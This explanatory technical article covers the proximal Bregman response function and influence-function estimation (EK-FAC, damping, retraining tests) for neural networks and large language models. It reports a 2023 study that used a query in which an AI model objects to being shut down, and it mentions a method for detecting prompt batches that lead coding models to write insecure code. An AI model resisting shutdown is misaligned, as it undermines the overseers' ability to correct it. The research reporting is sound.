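
Choi and colleagues report their method's improvement on Dogfish and ResNet9 relative to the version with one coefficient. The gains over the standard estimate are larger. For ResNet9, most of the gain comes from rescaling the shift, which needs no clusters.

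The clusters can be very unequal in size, as in one MNIST group of 6,000 images that split into clusters of 5,997 and 3. Yet leaving out the smaller cluster's contribution cut the median R² over all 100 groups from 0.995 to 0.636, so a few unusual examples can account for much of a group's effect.

Choi and colleagues also used the PBRF to find a warning sign for inaccurate estimates. In groups of 1% of the data, the squared error tended to be larger when the members' individual influence scores varied more. The median rank correlation between the error and this variation was 0.865 on Dogfish, 0.701 on MNIST and 0.525 for ResNet9. The variation can be calculated without the PBRF, but it is little help in predicting error for very large groups. With half the data removed, all three correlations were below 0.15.

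For Dogfish and MNIST, the optimizer started from the influence estimate instead of θˢ, which makes the MNIST test somewhat easier to pass. The starting point makes no difference for logistic regression, where Q has only one minimum. For the perceptron, starting from the estimate could lead the optimizer to a nearby local minimum, and a run that stopped early would also stay close to the estimate.

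In *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks*, Heo and colleagues adapted the PBRF to networks that classify the nodes of a graph by passing information along its edges. Their objective reweights the difference between the training losses on the original and edited graphs, rather than the loss on one example. With ε = −1/N, it favors network weights that give a higher loss on the original graph and a lower loss on the edited one. Changing an edge also alters the network's output even if the weights stay fixed, so they add a second term to the influence estimate for this direct effect.

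On Cora, a graph of papers linked by citations, the estimates had correlations of up to 0.95 with the computed changes, and 0.84 when Heo and colleagues inserted 100 edges at once. An earlier method for graphs scored only 0.09 and 0.14 on two of the measures. However, they compared their own estimates with their adapted PBRF and the earlier method's estimates with retraining. All five differences between retraining and an influence estimate could therefore lower the earlier method's scores, while only two could lower the new method's. The earlier method also lacked the term for the direct effect, which does not depend on any response function. Readers therefore cannot tell from the correlations which method would better predict retraining.

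They also ran a test that treats both methods alike. They used each method to choose graph edits that should lower the validation loss, then trained on the edited graph. On Cora, test accuracy rose from 81.0% to 82.1% with their method and was 80.9% with the earlier one.

Grosse and colleagues also compared estimates for language models with the PBRF.

### What agreement with the PBRF can establish

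An influence estimate and the PBRF use the same θˢ, λ and local objective. The exact estimate is the tangent to the PBRF, so the two must agree when ε is small enough. A high correlation between them shows that the solver is accurate and that the tangent is still a good approximation at the chosen ε, but not that the response predicts anything else of interest.

One could also compare other attribution methods with responses that favor them. Without the output penalty, minimizing Q amounts to a small gradient step on z. Plain dot products of gradients would match that response almost perfectly, although they ignore the rest of the training data. Someone could then truthfully report that dot products estimate this response very accurately, even though hardly anyone wants to know it.

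The comparison is still a test of the estimates, because the guarantee covers only small ε and exact solutions. LeNet's rank correlation of 0.52 and the mismatched ImageNet cases show that estimates can fail this test. Before the 2022 experiments, it was an open question whether the linear approximation would remain accurate in a deep network when ε = −1/N.

Bae and colleagues justify the PBRF partly by its use in developing better algorithms. Because influence estimates matched retraining so poorly, many researchers had turned to indirect tests, such as counting how many deliberately mislabeled examples the scores could find. When an estimate does poorly in such a test, researchers cannot tell whether the problem is the solver, the linearization or the whole approach. With a well-defined target, they can measure the effect of each algorithmic choice directly. Bae and colleagues add that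 earlier studies made retraining a fairer test by using strong weight decay or training to convergence, neither of which is typical in practice, while the PBRF can be applied to a model as it is.

Comparing estimates with the directly computed response is a good way to test how accurately an algorithm solves a given problem. Rank correlations alone would have hidden most of the errors that Choi and colleagues corrected, and comparing with retrained models would have mixed those errors with the effects of a different objective and training path.

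Comparing estimates with the PBRF is a weaker answer to the charge of circularity, because some of the most important choices in influence estimation change the PBRF. Each value of λ defines a different PBRF, so the comparison cannot determine which λ to use. The comparison also favors G over H by construction, but Hong and colleagues found that H gave better rankings when they compared estimates with retraining.

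Two-stage retraining is a more independent check because it minimizes the ordinary training loss and uses neither λ nor the Bregman divergence. The estimates correlate less strongly with its results (0.52 to 0.92) than with the PBRF, but a shared objective cannot explain these correlations.

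## Use in training-data attribution for large language models

Retraining a large language model even once takes so much compute that leave-one-out tests are impractical. Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic and the University of Toronto therefore adopted the PBRF as their target when they applied influence functions to language models in 2023. Their four models had about 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. The largest models in earlier influence studies had 300 million.

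Computation was one reason Grosse and colleagues used the PBRF for large language models. Another was that pretraining usually stops before convergence and has no unique solution, so the classical influence function formula has no clear meaning for these models. The PBRF gives a clear meaning to the damped Gauss-Newton formula that researchers were already using. Grosse and colleagues also accepted the 2022 argument that retraining is a poor test of what this formula approximates, but left open whether the PBRF captures the parts of training they ultimately wanted to understand.

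A query in their study is a prompt together with a completion, and the measured quantity f(θ) is the log-probability of the completion given the prompt. The score of a training sequence z is

−∇f(θˢ)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θˢ).

Because f is a log-probability and not a loss, a positive score now means that giving z more weight makes the completion more probable. For the largest model, G would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, so the calculation depends on a compact approximation.

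### EK-FAC step by step

Consider one layer that multiplies an input vector a, with M entries, by a weight matrix to produce an output vector with P entries. Let b be the gradient with respect to that output. By the chain rule, the gradient for the weights contains every entry of a times every entry of b. Written as one long vector, it is the Kronecker product a ⊗ b.

The first step rewrites G as the average of g gᵀ, where g is the gradient of the log-probability of labels sampled from the model's predictions. For a model that ends in a softmax and trains on cross-entropy, this is exact apart from sampling noise, provided that the loss on a sequence is summed, not averaged, over its tokens. Using the true next tokens as labels would give a different matrix.

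The second step ignores all interactions between layers, so G splits into one block per layer, and each block can be inverted separately. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its block still has 16 trillion entries.

K-FAC, which Martens and Grosse introduced in 2015 for training networks faster, splits each block into two small matrices:

average of (a aᵀ) ⊗ (b bᵀ) ≈ A ⊗ S,

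where A is the average of a aᵀ and S is the average of b bᵀ. In the example layer, A and S have 17 million entries between them. The inverse of A ⊗ S is A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹, so only the small matrices need inverting. The split is exact if the layer's inputs and the gradients at its outputs vary independently.

K-FAC can misestimate the curvature when a layer's inputs, a, and output gradients, b, are not independent. Suppose a layer has a single weight, with a = 1 and b = 3 on half of the data, and a = 3 and b = 1 on the other half. The weight's gradient ab is always 3, so the true curvature is 9. K-FAC multiplies the average of a², which is 5, by the average of b², also 5, and gets 25. Without damping, the predicted shift would be only 36% of the correct size.

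EK-FAC, which George and colleagues proposed in 2018, corrects this error. It keeps the eigenvectors of A ⊗ S but replaces their eigenvalues. To find the new ones, it runs data through the model again and averages the squared component of the gradient along each eigenvector. In the single-weight layer, this gives exactly 9. In a larger layer, the average curvature along each eigenvector is right, but the eigenvectors still come from K-FAC, and EK-FAC ignores how the gradient components along different eigenvectors vary together.

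To compute an inverse-Hessian-vector product, a program rotates the gradient into the eigenvector basis, divides each component by its eigenvalue plus λ, and rotates the result back. It needs to compute the eigenvectors only once per model. After that, each query takes a few matrix multiplications, whereas LiSSA has to rerun its whole iteration.

In a language model, each token in a sequence adds its own a ⊗ b to the gradient of the same weights. The mean squared gradient for 512 tokens is 512 times that of one token if their contributions are independent and average zero, and 512² times if they are identical. Topic words are probably closer to the identical case, and grammatical roles closer to the independent one. Grosse and colleagues computed A and S as if the tokens were independent, then fitted the eigenvalues with gradients summed over whole sequences, so at least the curvature along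 each direction includes the correlations between tokens.

Zhu and Cangelosi argue that EK-FAC has a significantly smaller error than LiSSA for large models. Their derivation assumes that EK-FAC's eigenvectors match those of G exactly, so that only the eigenvalues can be wrong. But G generally has eigenvectors that span several layers, which EK-FAC cannot represent. Hong and colleagues found that the eigenvalue correction reduced the loss of accuracy from the Kronecker factorization but did not remove it.

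### Which response the method estimates

With these approximations, the shift δ in the weights minimizes

½ Σ δₗᵀ(Ĝₗ + λₗI)δₗ + ε ∇L(z, θˢ)ᵀδ,

where the sum runs over layers l and Ĝₗ is the EK-FAC approximation for one layer. This differs in three ways from the linearized objective for the whole network.

Grosse and colleagues let only the weights of the multilayer-perceptron (MLP) layers change, holding the attention weights and embeddings fixed. They chose the MLP layers partly because these contain most of the parameters and earlier research had located factual knowledge there. A transformer alternates MLP layers, which process each token position separately, with attention layers, which carry information between positions. They acknowledge that this restriction to MLP layers probably misses some influence. If a training sequence would mainly teach the model to attend to an earlier word,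 its influence score may be close to zero.

The approximation calculates the output penalty for each layer as if the other layers were fixed, then adds the results. Suppose that a change in one layer raises a logit by 0.1 and a change in another lowers it by 0.1. The output stays the same, but the approximation counts a squared change of 0.02. If both changes raise the logit by 0.1, the true squared change is 0.04, but the approximation still counts 0.02. Treating the layers separately also lets the influence score be written as a sum of one term per layer, which Grosse and colleagues used to study which parts of the network contributed to an influence.

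Each layer also has its own damping λ, set to 0.1 times the mean of the layer's fitted eigenvalues. In the PBRF, this corresponds to a weight penalty whose strength differs between layers, which makes the penalty depend less on the scale of the weights. If one doubles all the weights of a ReLU layer and halves those of the next (leaving biases aside), the first layer's curvature falls to a quarter of its value. Its λ falls by the same factor, which exactly offsets the fourfold increase in squared distance. The rule does not help if only some units in a layer have been rescaled.

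If damping is set in proportion to the mean eigenvalue, it can be large relative to the curvature in most directions, because a few large eigenvalues dominate the mean. For example, if 1% of the directions in a layer have a curvature of 100 and the rest have 0.01, the mean is about 1, and a λ of a tenth of the mean is about 0.1. That is ten times the curvature in 99% of the directions.

Freezing weights and choosing λ for each layer determine which PBRF one estimates. Treating layers separately and assuming Kronecker structure only approximate that PBRF's output penalty, so they add to the solver error.

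### Validation on small networks and one language model

Grosse and colleagues tested EK-FAC on small datasets, using perceptrons with two hidden layers for Concrete, Energy, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and a ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10. For each dataset they chose 500 random training examples, estimated the influence of each on the loss of one random test example, and computed the PBRF by running the Adam optimizer until it converged. They averaged the Pearson correlations between the estimates and the PBRF over 10 test examples. This design tests how well EK-FAC compares many training examples for the same query, as attribution requires, whereas the 2022 comparisons used 20 deletions.

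"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" (Grosse et al., 2023) compares EK-FAC with LiSSA and with plain dot products of gradients. On every dataset, EK-FAC and LiSSA both correlated more strongly with the PBRF than the dot products did. EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA and at least ten times faster when scoring several queries. Using curvature therefore improves the estimates, and replacing an iterative solver with a fitted approximation loses little accuracy, at least in networks of the size tested.

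The language-model test used the 810-million-parameter model and five queries, including one in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down and one about producing paperclips. Grosse and colleagues approximated the PBRF with a large number of Adam steps, because they could not be confident of minimizing the objective accurately in a model this large. As before, EK-FAC matched LiSSA, and both did better than dot products. The sequences with the highest EK-FAC scores shared words with the query, while those with the highest dot products had no noticeable connection to it.

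It is not entirely clear which PBRF served as the reference, because the experiment's description specifies neither the weight penalty nor whether the attention weights could change. If the attention weights could change, part of the remaining disagreement would come from the choice of parameters and not from EK-FAC.

A random sample of 500 sequences is also unlikely to contain the sequences people look at. In a scan of 5 million sequences, Grosse and colleagues defined the extreme tail of the influence distribution as the top 500, or 0.01%. A random sample of 500 has about a 5% chance of including even one of them. A high correlation in the sample is therefore weak evidence that EK-FAC ranks the top sequences correctly.

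Grosse and colleagues did not compare estimates with the PBRF for the three larger models. For the 52-billion-parameter model, they saved memory by splitting each of the matrices A and S into two blocks and ignoring interactions between them. They tested this approximation on the 810-million-parameter model, where it slightly lowered the correlation with the full EK-FAC scores. On the 52-billion-parameter model, they tested compressing the query gradients, which changed the scores very little. Both tests compare one version of EK-FAC with another, so neither would detect an error that the versions share.

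### How to read a score

Grosse and colleagues include the factor ε = 1/N in their influence scores, so a score of 1 means that adding a copy of the sequence to the training set raises the log-probability of the whole completion by 1, which multiplies its probability by e, or about 2.7. A score of 0.1 raises the probability by about 10.5%. They plotted the score distributions for eight queries on the 52-billion-parameter model. In these distributions, scores above 0.1 were rare and none exceeded 1.

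With the PBRF as the target, "adding a copy" of a sequence means adjusting the finished model to give the sequence more weight, rather than pretraining again with the extra copy in the corpus. The adjustment is subject to the PBRF's two penalties, and only the MLP weights can change. Likewise, a score of −1 for removal does not imply that a model pretrained without the sequence would give the completion a lower probability by the corresponding factor.

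The absolute size of a score also depends on the damping, λ, which in turn depends on each model's own curvature, so comparisons of absolute scores between models need care. For the paperclips query, a sequence that only repeated the word "paper" scored 0.910 in the smallest model, while an article about self-aware machines scored 0.075 in the largest. The ranking within each model is easier to interpret than the difference between these two scores.

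Long completions typically have log-probabilities far below −1, so a single sequence with a score of 0.1 accounts for little of what the model had to learn. Grosse and colleagues conclude that the model learned the completions from many sequences together. This is plausible but goes beyond what the PBRF measures, because a sequence that the model already predicts almost perfectly gets a score near zero, however much the model learned from it earlier in training.

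### Findings from 2023

For most queries, Grosse and colleagues scanned at least 10 million pretraining sequences of 512 tokens each. They scanned a fraction of the corpus because computing gradients for all of it would have taken as much computation as pretraining. For some queries they instead selected 10,000 candidates by word overlap, which requires less computation but tends to exclude sequences with related meanings but different words.

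Grosse and colleagues' most consistent finding was that influence became more abstract in larger models. For the shutdown query, the top sequences in the smallest model shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the completion but had little to do with its subject. In the 52-billion-parameter model, they included a science-fiction scene with a lonely computer and a story about a man near death in a desert. The top sequences for the paperclips query shifted similarly, from repeated words to articles about the risks of advanced AI. Grosse and colleagues took these patterns as evidence that the assistant was imitating its training data at an abstract level rather than planning for itself, though they could not rule out planning. The completions came from a fine-tuned assistant larger than any of the four models studied, so the scores concern what pretraining made possible rather than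 why the assistant chose a particular answer.

Influence also depended strongly on word order. For an English-to-Mandarin translation query, a training sequence with each English sentence before its translation had an influence score of 0.116. Reversing the order cut the score to 0.030, close to the 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone. This may be because a transformer's lower layers represent the words it has read while its upper layers form predictions, so learning a fact in one direction changes different weights from learning it in the other. Grosse and colleagues add that models might still generalize across word orders through nonlinear changes during training, which a response close to the final weights would miss.

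### From a new target to a standard justification

By November 2026, the PBRF had become part of the standard explanation of influence functions for language models. The interpretability survey by Barez and colleagues derives the damped formula from it, then presents K-FAC and EK-FAC as ways to make the formula practical to compute. It also describes ASTRA, a more accurate solver that Wang and colleagues developed in 2025, which uses EK-FAC as a preconditioner. ASTRA repeatedly calculates how far its current answer is from solving the equation with G itself, then multiplies this remainder by the EK-FAC inverse to get the next correction. This preconditioning speeds up progress in the nearly flat directions.

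Barez and colleagues suggest that attribution could help developers filter out training data that leads to harmful behavior. But they say it is still unclear whether influence functions can identify that data, and they do not treat the justification based on the proximal Bregman response function as settling whether the scores are reliable.

*Steering by Influence*, from October 2026, cites the PBRF to justify choosing examples for activation steering by their influence scores. Steering changes a model's internal activations while it generates text, here by mapping them towards the activations on examples of a concept. The paper's method calculates an EK-FAC score for each example in each MLP layer and gives more weight to examples with high scores, whereas the usual method weights all examples equally. The query consists of prompts with two completions each, one containing the concept and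 one without it.

The target here differs from the PBRF of the original training set because the steering examples need not come from the training data and the curvature is estimated from 100 extracts of Wikipedia articles. The corresponding output penalty would keep the model's predictions steady on those extracts, but not on dialogue or code. With so few texts, the fitted eigenvalues are probably also noisy.

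The experiments test whether the scores are useful for steering, with mixed results. With one steering method, the share of Gemma-2-2B's continuations that an AI judge called toxic fell from 34.4% without steering to 9.5% with equal weights and 1.8% with influence weights. In Llama-3.2-3B, it fell from 26.8% to 10.1% and 5.2%. But in a test of the other method, meant to make Llama write about everyday objects, the concept appeared in only 2.9% of outputs with influence weights, compared with 3.5% without steering. The influence weights also badly damaged the model's ability to predict ordinary text. The experiments don't measure how closely the scores match the PBRF, because a poor estimate of the response could still supply useful weights.

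Quinzan and colleagues also cite the PBRF to interpret their scores, but simplify the calculation much further. Their method, CodeSIFT, looks for batches of prompts that lead a coding model to write insecure code. It needs no query because it measures only how far a generated answer would move the parameters. They tested it on three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. Its best result was an AUROC of 0.98, meaning a contaminated batch scored higher than a clean one 98% of the time.

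CodeSIFT saves computation by omitting the eigenvalue correction and using only one of the two K-FAC matrices for each layer, which in effect replaces the other with the identity. It also scales every gradient to the same length before estimating curvature. Quinzan and colleagues say they need a statistic for comparing batches, not a faithful influence estimate.

Their explanation of the score is less convincing. They say the shift is large when the model can fit an answer only by departing far from its existing predictions. But in the formula, directions that change the predictions a lot have high curvature, which makes the shift along them small. A large shift means the gradient is large or lies in directions that barely change the model's predictions on ordinary code. This would also explain why the score can detect unusual code.

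### Diffusion models

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. Training usually minimizes the squared error between the predicted and actual noise. The PBRF therefore applies directly, and its output penalty is half the squared change in the predicted noise, averaged over images and noise levels.

*Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024) brought K-FAC influence estimates to diffusion models and cites both the 2022 paper on the PBRF and Grosse and colleagues. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) adopts the 2024 paper's layer-by-layer approximation of G. The later paper derives its score from a Newton update, which multiplies a gradient by an inverse curvature matrix. The two approaches are closely related because a single Newton step from θˢ solves the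 linearized proximal Bregman objective exactly.

Attribution scores for diffusion models, unlike those for language models, depend on a choice of noise levels to average over, because the loss on an image depends on how much noise is added. The 2026 paper draws the noise levels from the schedule that the model follows when generating images. It cites a finding by Serrà and colleagues, also from 2026, that matching this schedule can greatly improve attribution. In terms of the PBRF, changing the noise levels changes the reweighted loss L(z, θ), and therefore the response.

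### Studies that retrain language models

Other studies test influence scores by retraining the model on modified data. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) used EK-FAC to find pretraining documents that influence answers to reasoning questions. Its appendix describes retraining experiments that motivated using EK-FAC to estimate how pretraining data affects accuracy.

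In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed retraining test to study how language models learn grammatical rules from sentences that do not directly contain the construction in question. They trained five transformers with about 67 million parameters on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and used EK-FAC to score every sentence for 15 grammatical phenomena. They measured each phenomenon with pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and held out some pairs for testing.

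Dai and colleagues cite the PBRF to explain that a score describes how the trained model responds to more weight on a sentence, and does not directly predict the result of retraining. But they also trained new models from scratch for each phenomenon, leaving out the 60,000 most influential sentences that did not contain the construction (about 2.5% of the corpus) and keeping the same initialization and data order.

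Removing these sentences lowered accuracy on the held-out pairs more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency, for all 15 phenomena and all five models. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing a phenomenon's own sentences lowered its accuracy by a median of 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 points for removing another phenomenon's sentences.

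This result is compatible with the poor leave-one-out correlations reported in 2022, because removing 60,000 high-scoring sentences has a much larger effect than removing one random example. The experiment shows that the scores can identify a group of sentences whose removal matters in cold-start retraining, but it does not test the ranking within the group or the predicted size of the effect. Removing sentences chosen by word overlap also did less damage than removing the high-scoring ones, but the controls did not include another gradient-based method, so the experiment does not show that the curvature matrix caused the improvement.

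Dai and colleagues also divide each score by a measure of the example's own gradient g:

√(gᵀBg), where B is the EK-FAC approximation to (G + λI)⁻¹.

For a given ε, the predicted shift is −εBg, and the PBRF's two penalties on it add up to ½ε²gᵀBg. Dividing by √(gᵀBg) therefore compares sentences at the same total penalty, as if each had its own ε. An unusual sentence with a very large gradient no longer ranks highly just because it would move the model further. However, the normalized scores don't describe the effect of adding one copy of each sentence.

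*Under the Influence*, from November 2026, criticizes earlier attribution studies on pretraining data, including the one on reasoning, for not checking whether high-scoring examples have the property that matters for the behavior. A sentence might score highly because it shares with the query some other feature that often occurs alongside that property. Retraining can show that a selected set of examples affects a behavior without showing which feature is responsible. The paper proposes training one model on a base dataset plus examples with the property, and another on the base dataset alone, to confirm that only the added examples teach the behavior. Because the source of the behavior is then known, one can test whether influence scores find it.

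Grosse and colleagues left out fine-tuned models, partly because fine-tuning adjusts many parameters with comparatively little data, so the result depends heavily on the optimizer and on what the model learned in pretraining. Also, if the PBRF's training set contains only the fine-tuning examples, the output penalty covers only those, and only the weight penalty limits changes to the rest of the model's behavior. Zhu and Cangelosi point to SOURCE, a 2024 attribution method by Bae and colleagues for models trained in several stages, which combines influence functions with differentiation through the training steps.

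*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) compares three interventions on the same influence-selected fine-tuning examples: deleting them, giving them more weight, and rewriting their responses. It tracks the effects through the training run. The influence formula also covers rewriting, because replacing an example z with a new version z′ amounts to removing z and adding z′. The predicted effect is the score of z′ minus that of z, each multiplied by 1/N. A rewritten example can therefore have a large predicted effect even if the original had almost none.

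This paper cites the 2022 work as a warning rather than a justification, listing it among studies in which influence estimates corresponded weakly to the effects of reweighting or filtering data in large language models. That overstates the scope of the 2022 work, since the only language model it tested was a two-layer transformer. The paper also describes Infusion, a 2026 method by Rosser and colleagues that uses influence functions to make small, targeted changes to training data. Infusion changed behavior reliably only in vision models, and its effects in transformers and language models faded with longer training.

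## Whether the estimates predict continued training of the finished model

The PBRF describes a small change to a finished model. One way to test the estimates on a real change is to continue training from θˢ twice, once on all the data and once with one example reweighted, and compare the results. Both runs start where the influence formula takes its gradients, so the comparison is a fairer test of a local estimate than retraining from scratch. But they minimize the ordinary training loss without the PBRF's two penalties, so the estimates are not guaranteed to match the outcome.

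### Damping as a limited number of training steps

Ordinary training has no penalty on distance from θˢ, but stopping after a limited number of steps has a similar effect. Suppose the loss is quadratic with curvature σ along some direction, and the example z has a constant gradient g along it. Both runs take K gradient steps with learning rate η. Each step adds −εηg to the gap between the runs and multiplies the gap that already exists by 1 − ησ. After K steps, the gap is

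−ε g [1 − (1 − ησ)ᴷ] / σ ≈ −ε g [1 − exp(−ηKσ)] / σ.

The damped influence formula gives −ε g/(σ + λ). In steep directions, both expressions approach −ε g/σ. In flat directions, the runs move apart by −ε g ηK and the formula gives −ε g/λ, so the two match if

λ = 1/(ηK).

*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) derives this value from the steps of stochastic gradient descent, using the average gradient and Hessian over a stretch of training. The derivation justifies the damped formula without using the PBRF and relates λ to a number of training steps. With a learning rate of 0.1, for example, λ = 0.001 corresponds to 10,000 steps.

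The table shows how far a gradient component of 0.01 moves the parameters per unit of ε, for λ = 0.001 and for training that stops at ηK = 1,000:

| Curvature σ | Damped formula | Early stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.001 | 5.0 | 6.3 |
| 0.000001 | 9.990 | 9.995 |

Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, made the same comparison for linear regression, with infinitely small steps. They point out that no choice of λ makes early stopping and the penalty agree at every curvature. With λ = 1/(ηK), early stopping always gives the larger shift, and the gap is largest, at up to 30%, where the curvature is about 1.8 times λ. They also proved that the expected squared error of the early-stopped solution is at most 1.69 times that of the penalized one, whatever the stopping time.

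These results are for losses with fixed curvature. In a deep network, the curvature changes as the weights move.

### How a small reweighting spreads through later steps

Let θₜ be the weights after t steps of continued training, and let rₜ be their derivative with respect to ε at ε = 0. Schioppa and colleagues, whose Theorem 1 concerned a fixed leftover gradient, also derived how this derivative develops during training. In step-by-step form, their result is

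rₜ₊₁ = rₜ − ηₜHₜrₜ − ηₜ∇L(z, θₜ),

where Hₜ is the Hessian of the loss on the current batch. The last term is the direct push from z. The middle term appears because earlier pushes have already separated the two runs, so the rest of the data now gives them different gradients. TracIn adds up only the direct pushes, so it would give the same total if the steps came in another order.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* uses the same recursion and notes that a program can update rₜ alongside the weights without storing the whole training run.

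Each sufficiently small step shrinks an old difference in directions with positive curvature, but not in other directions. If the Hessian and the gradient of z then become constant, rₜ stops changing when it reaches −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ), which is the classical influence formula. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* proves a version of this result for long training runs without assuming a convex loss.

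Where the curvature is negative, each step enlarges the difference. At a learning rate of 0.1, a difference along a direction with an eigenvalue of −5, like the most negative one in Schioppa and colleagues' ResNet, would grow by half at every step. If the curvature stayed the same, the difference would be about 58 times as large after ten steps.

Their Theorem 3 bounds the total growth. Let τ be the sum of the learning rates over all steps, so that τ = ηK when the rate is constant. Let A limit how quickly the gradient can change from one point to another, and let Cε limit how much the reweighting changes it. The distance between the two runs is then at most

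Cε τ (1 + exp(2Aτ)).

The bound follows from the recursion, since each step multiplies the existing distance by at most 1 + ηA and adds at most ηCε. The bound grows roughly in proportion to τ at first and exponentially later. With A = 100, the exponential is about 7 at τ = 0.01 and nearly 500 million at τ = 0.1.

This bound is a worst case that treats all curvature as negative. It also holds for a convex loss, where the two runs never drift apart in this way. The bound is proportional to ε, so at any fixed τ the tangent could still be accurate for a small enough reweighting. Determining whether real training runs diverge this fast requires experiments.

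### Fading influence in BERT and a ResNet

Schioppa and colleagues ran these experiments on BERT, an early language model that they fine-tuned to classify film reviews from the SST-2 dataset as positive or negative, and on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. They kept the batch order and all other random choices the same in every run.

First, they continued training from an intermediate checkpoint while giving 16 training examples an extra weight ε at every step. The distance from the ordinary run grew exponentially with τ, quickly at first and then more slowly. In BERT's slower phase, a straight line fitted the logarithm of the distance well (R² of at least 0.9), with a slope between 30 and 130 depending on ε. At BERT's fine-tuning learning rate of 0.00001, the distance would double every 530 to 2,300 steps.

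The slope's dependence on ε is a bigger problem for influence functions than the exponential growth. If the response were proportional to ε, a larger ε would raise the whole line without changing its slope. The differing slopes therefore suggest that the tangent at ε = 0 was already a poor approximation to the response at the values of ε tested.

They measured how long influence scores remained accurate. They chose 32 training examples and 16 test examples, reduced the weight of one training example at a time, and continued training. After each step, they compared every test loss with its value in an ordinary run, then correlated the 512 differences with scores computed before continued training began. They repeated this nine times with different examples.

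For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps, then fell quickly and fluctuated around zero. For the ResNet, the correlation for dot-product scores peaked at only about 0.3 but took longer to fade. BERT's correlation also lasted longer with plain stochastic gradient descent than with the Adam optimizer. Starting from a later checkpoint made no qualitative difference.

This fading could have two causes, which the experiment does not separate. One is that training moves the model away from the point where the scores were accurate, so its gradients and curvature change. This would happen however small ε was. The other is that the response may stop being proportional to ε, which is more likely here than in an ordinary removal because the reweighting was 500 times as strong. Schioppa and colleagues subtracted a hundredth of the example's loss at every step, whereas removing one of CIFAR-10's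 50,000 training images subtracts one fifty-thousandth.

They also did not test the damped Gauss-Newton formula. They computed their scores from dot products or from the full Hessian with a solver that can handle negative curvature. (With the usual conjugate gradient method, the Hessian-based scores had no predictive power.) The experiment is good evidence that local predictions stop being accurate as training continues, but it doesn't show how long the standard formula's predictions would have stayed accurate.

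### Correcting mistakes in a few steps

Even if influence scores are accurate only for a short stretch of training, they may still help with changes that need only a few steps. Schioppa and colleagues tested this on misclassified test examples. For each, they found the 50 training examples that most supported the wrong prediction, relabeled them with the correct class, and fine-tuned the model for at most 50 steps with extra weight on them. In a variant, they kept the original labels and gave extra weight to the 50 examples that most opposed the wrong prediction. The control relabeled random training examples from the wrongly predicted class.

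For BERT, both methods corrected far more mistakes than the control. For the ResNet, relabeling raised the success rate by only 2% on average and took 6% fewer steps. The variant without relabeling didn't work for the ResNet because only 54% of the opposing examples had the label the test image needed. Evidence against the wrong answer supports the right one when there are only two classes, but with ten it may favor one of the eight other wrong answers.

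Correcting predictions this way is a practical use for influence scores but an easy test of their accuracy, because flipping a prediction only requires moving the model in roughly the right direction. The ResNet results show that random relabeled examples can do nearly as well. The fifty steps also involved more training than their number suggests. The correction runs used a learning rate of 0.001, 100 times BERT's fine-tuning rate, so their summed learning rate equals that of 5,000 ordinary steps.

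### Further training as a standard

Many people study models they have downloaded, with no access to the training code or earlier checkpoints. Wei and colleagues argue that these users cannot find out how much an example contributed to the original training, but can measure how sensitive the finished model is to it. They propose further training as the standard for measuring this sensitivity. One continues training with and without the example, subtracts one result from the other as in two-stage retraining, and averages the difference over many random batch orders.

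They then show that the common gradient methods approximate this procedure. They expand the training loss R around θˢ and add the penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖² to keep the change small. If we keep only the first-order terms of the expansion, further training on all the data shifts the weights by −∇R(θˢ)/λ. Increasing the weight of z by ε changes this shift to −[∇R(θˢ) + ε∇L(z, θˢ)]/λ. Subtracting the first shift from the second cancels ∇R(θˢ) and leaves −ε∇L(z, θˢ)/λ. The predicted effect on a query is therefore proportional to the dot product of the query's gradient and the gradient of z.

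With second-order terms, the difference between the two shifts is approximately

−ε (H + λI)⁻¹ [∇L(z, θˢ) + ∇²L(z, θˢ)Δ],

where Δ is the shift from further training on all the data. Without the term containing Δ, this is the damped influence formula with the full Hessian. The extra term accounts for the change in the gradient of z as training continues. In the ten-example model, for instance, finishing the training shrinks the outlier's gradient from −2 to −1.8. Existing methods leave this term out, and Wei and colleagues did the same in their main experiments. The PBRF has no counterpart to it, because its model stays at θˢ when ε is zero.

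They compared eight gradient methods with further training on six datasets. They trained perceptrons on four tabular datasets: Concrete, Energy, FICO (credit applications) and Folktables (income and census data). They used a small ResNet for CIFAR-10 and BERT for SST-2. For each dataset, they left out 50 or 100 training examples, one at a time, and ran further training with 100 different batch orders per example. The BERT runs alone took about 1,000 GPU-hours. They measured agreement by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the estimated effects on a query are proportional to the measured ones.

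At the start of further training, dot products were among the most accurate methods, but their similarity to the measured effects declined as training went on. DataInf, a version of influence functions that takes little compute, behaved almost the same way. For influence estimates that used G with the conjugate gradient method or LiSSA, similarity did not decline and sometimes improved, but it never reached the highest level achieved by dot products. LiSSA did consistently worse with the full Hessian than with G. EK-FAC was at least as good as LiSSA on Folktables, CIFAR-10 and SST-2, and worse on the other three datasets.

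All methods did much worse on images and text than on tabular data. On SST-2, leaving out a training example usually had almost no effect, and the same two phrases, "outnumber the hits by three-to-one" and "a fresh infusion", were the most influential for nearly every test sentence. The cosine similarity therefore depends largely on how a method scores one or two examples.

Part of the disagreement came from randomness in the further training. Averaging over more batch orders brought the measured effects closer to the estimates in every case, and most of the improvement came in the first 10 or 20 runs. On the Concrete and Energy datasets, Wei and colleagues also compared the estimates with retraining from scratch and found almost no correlation.

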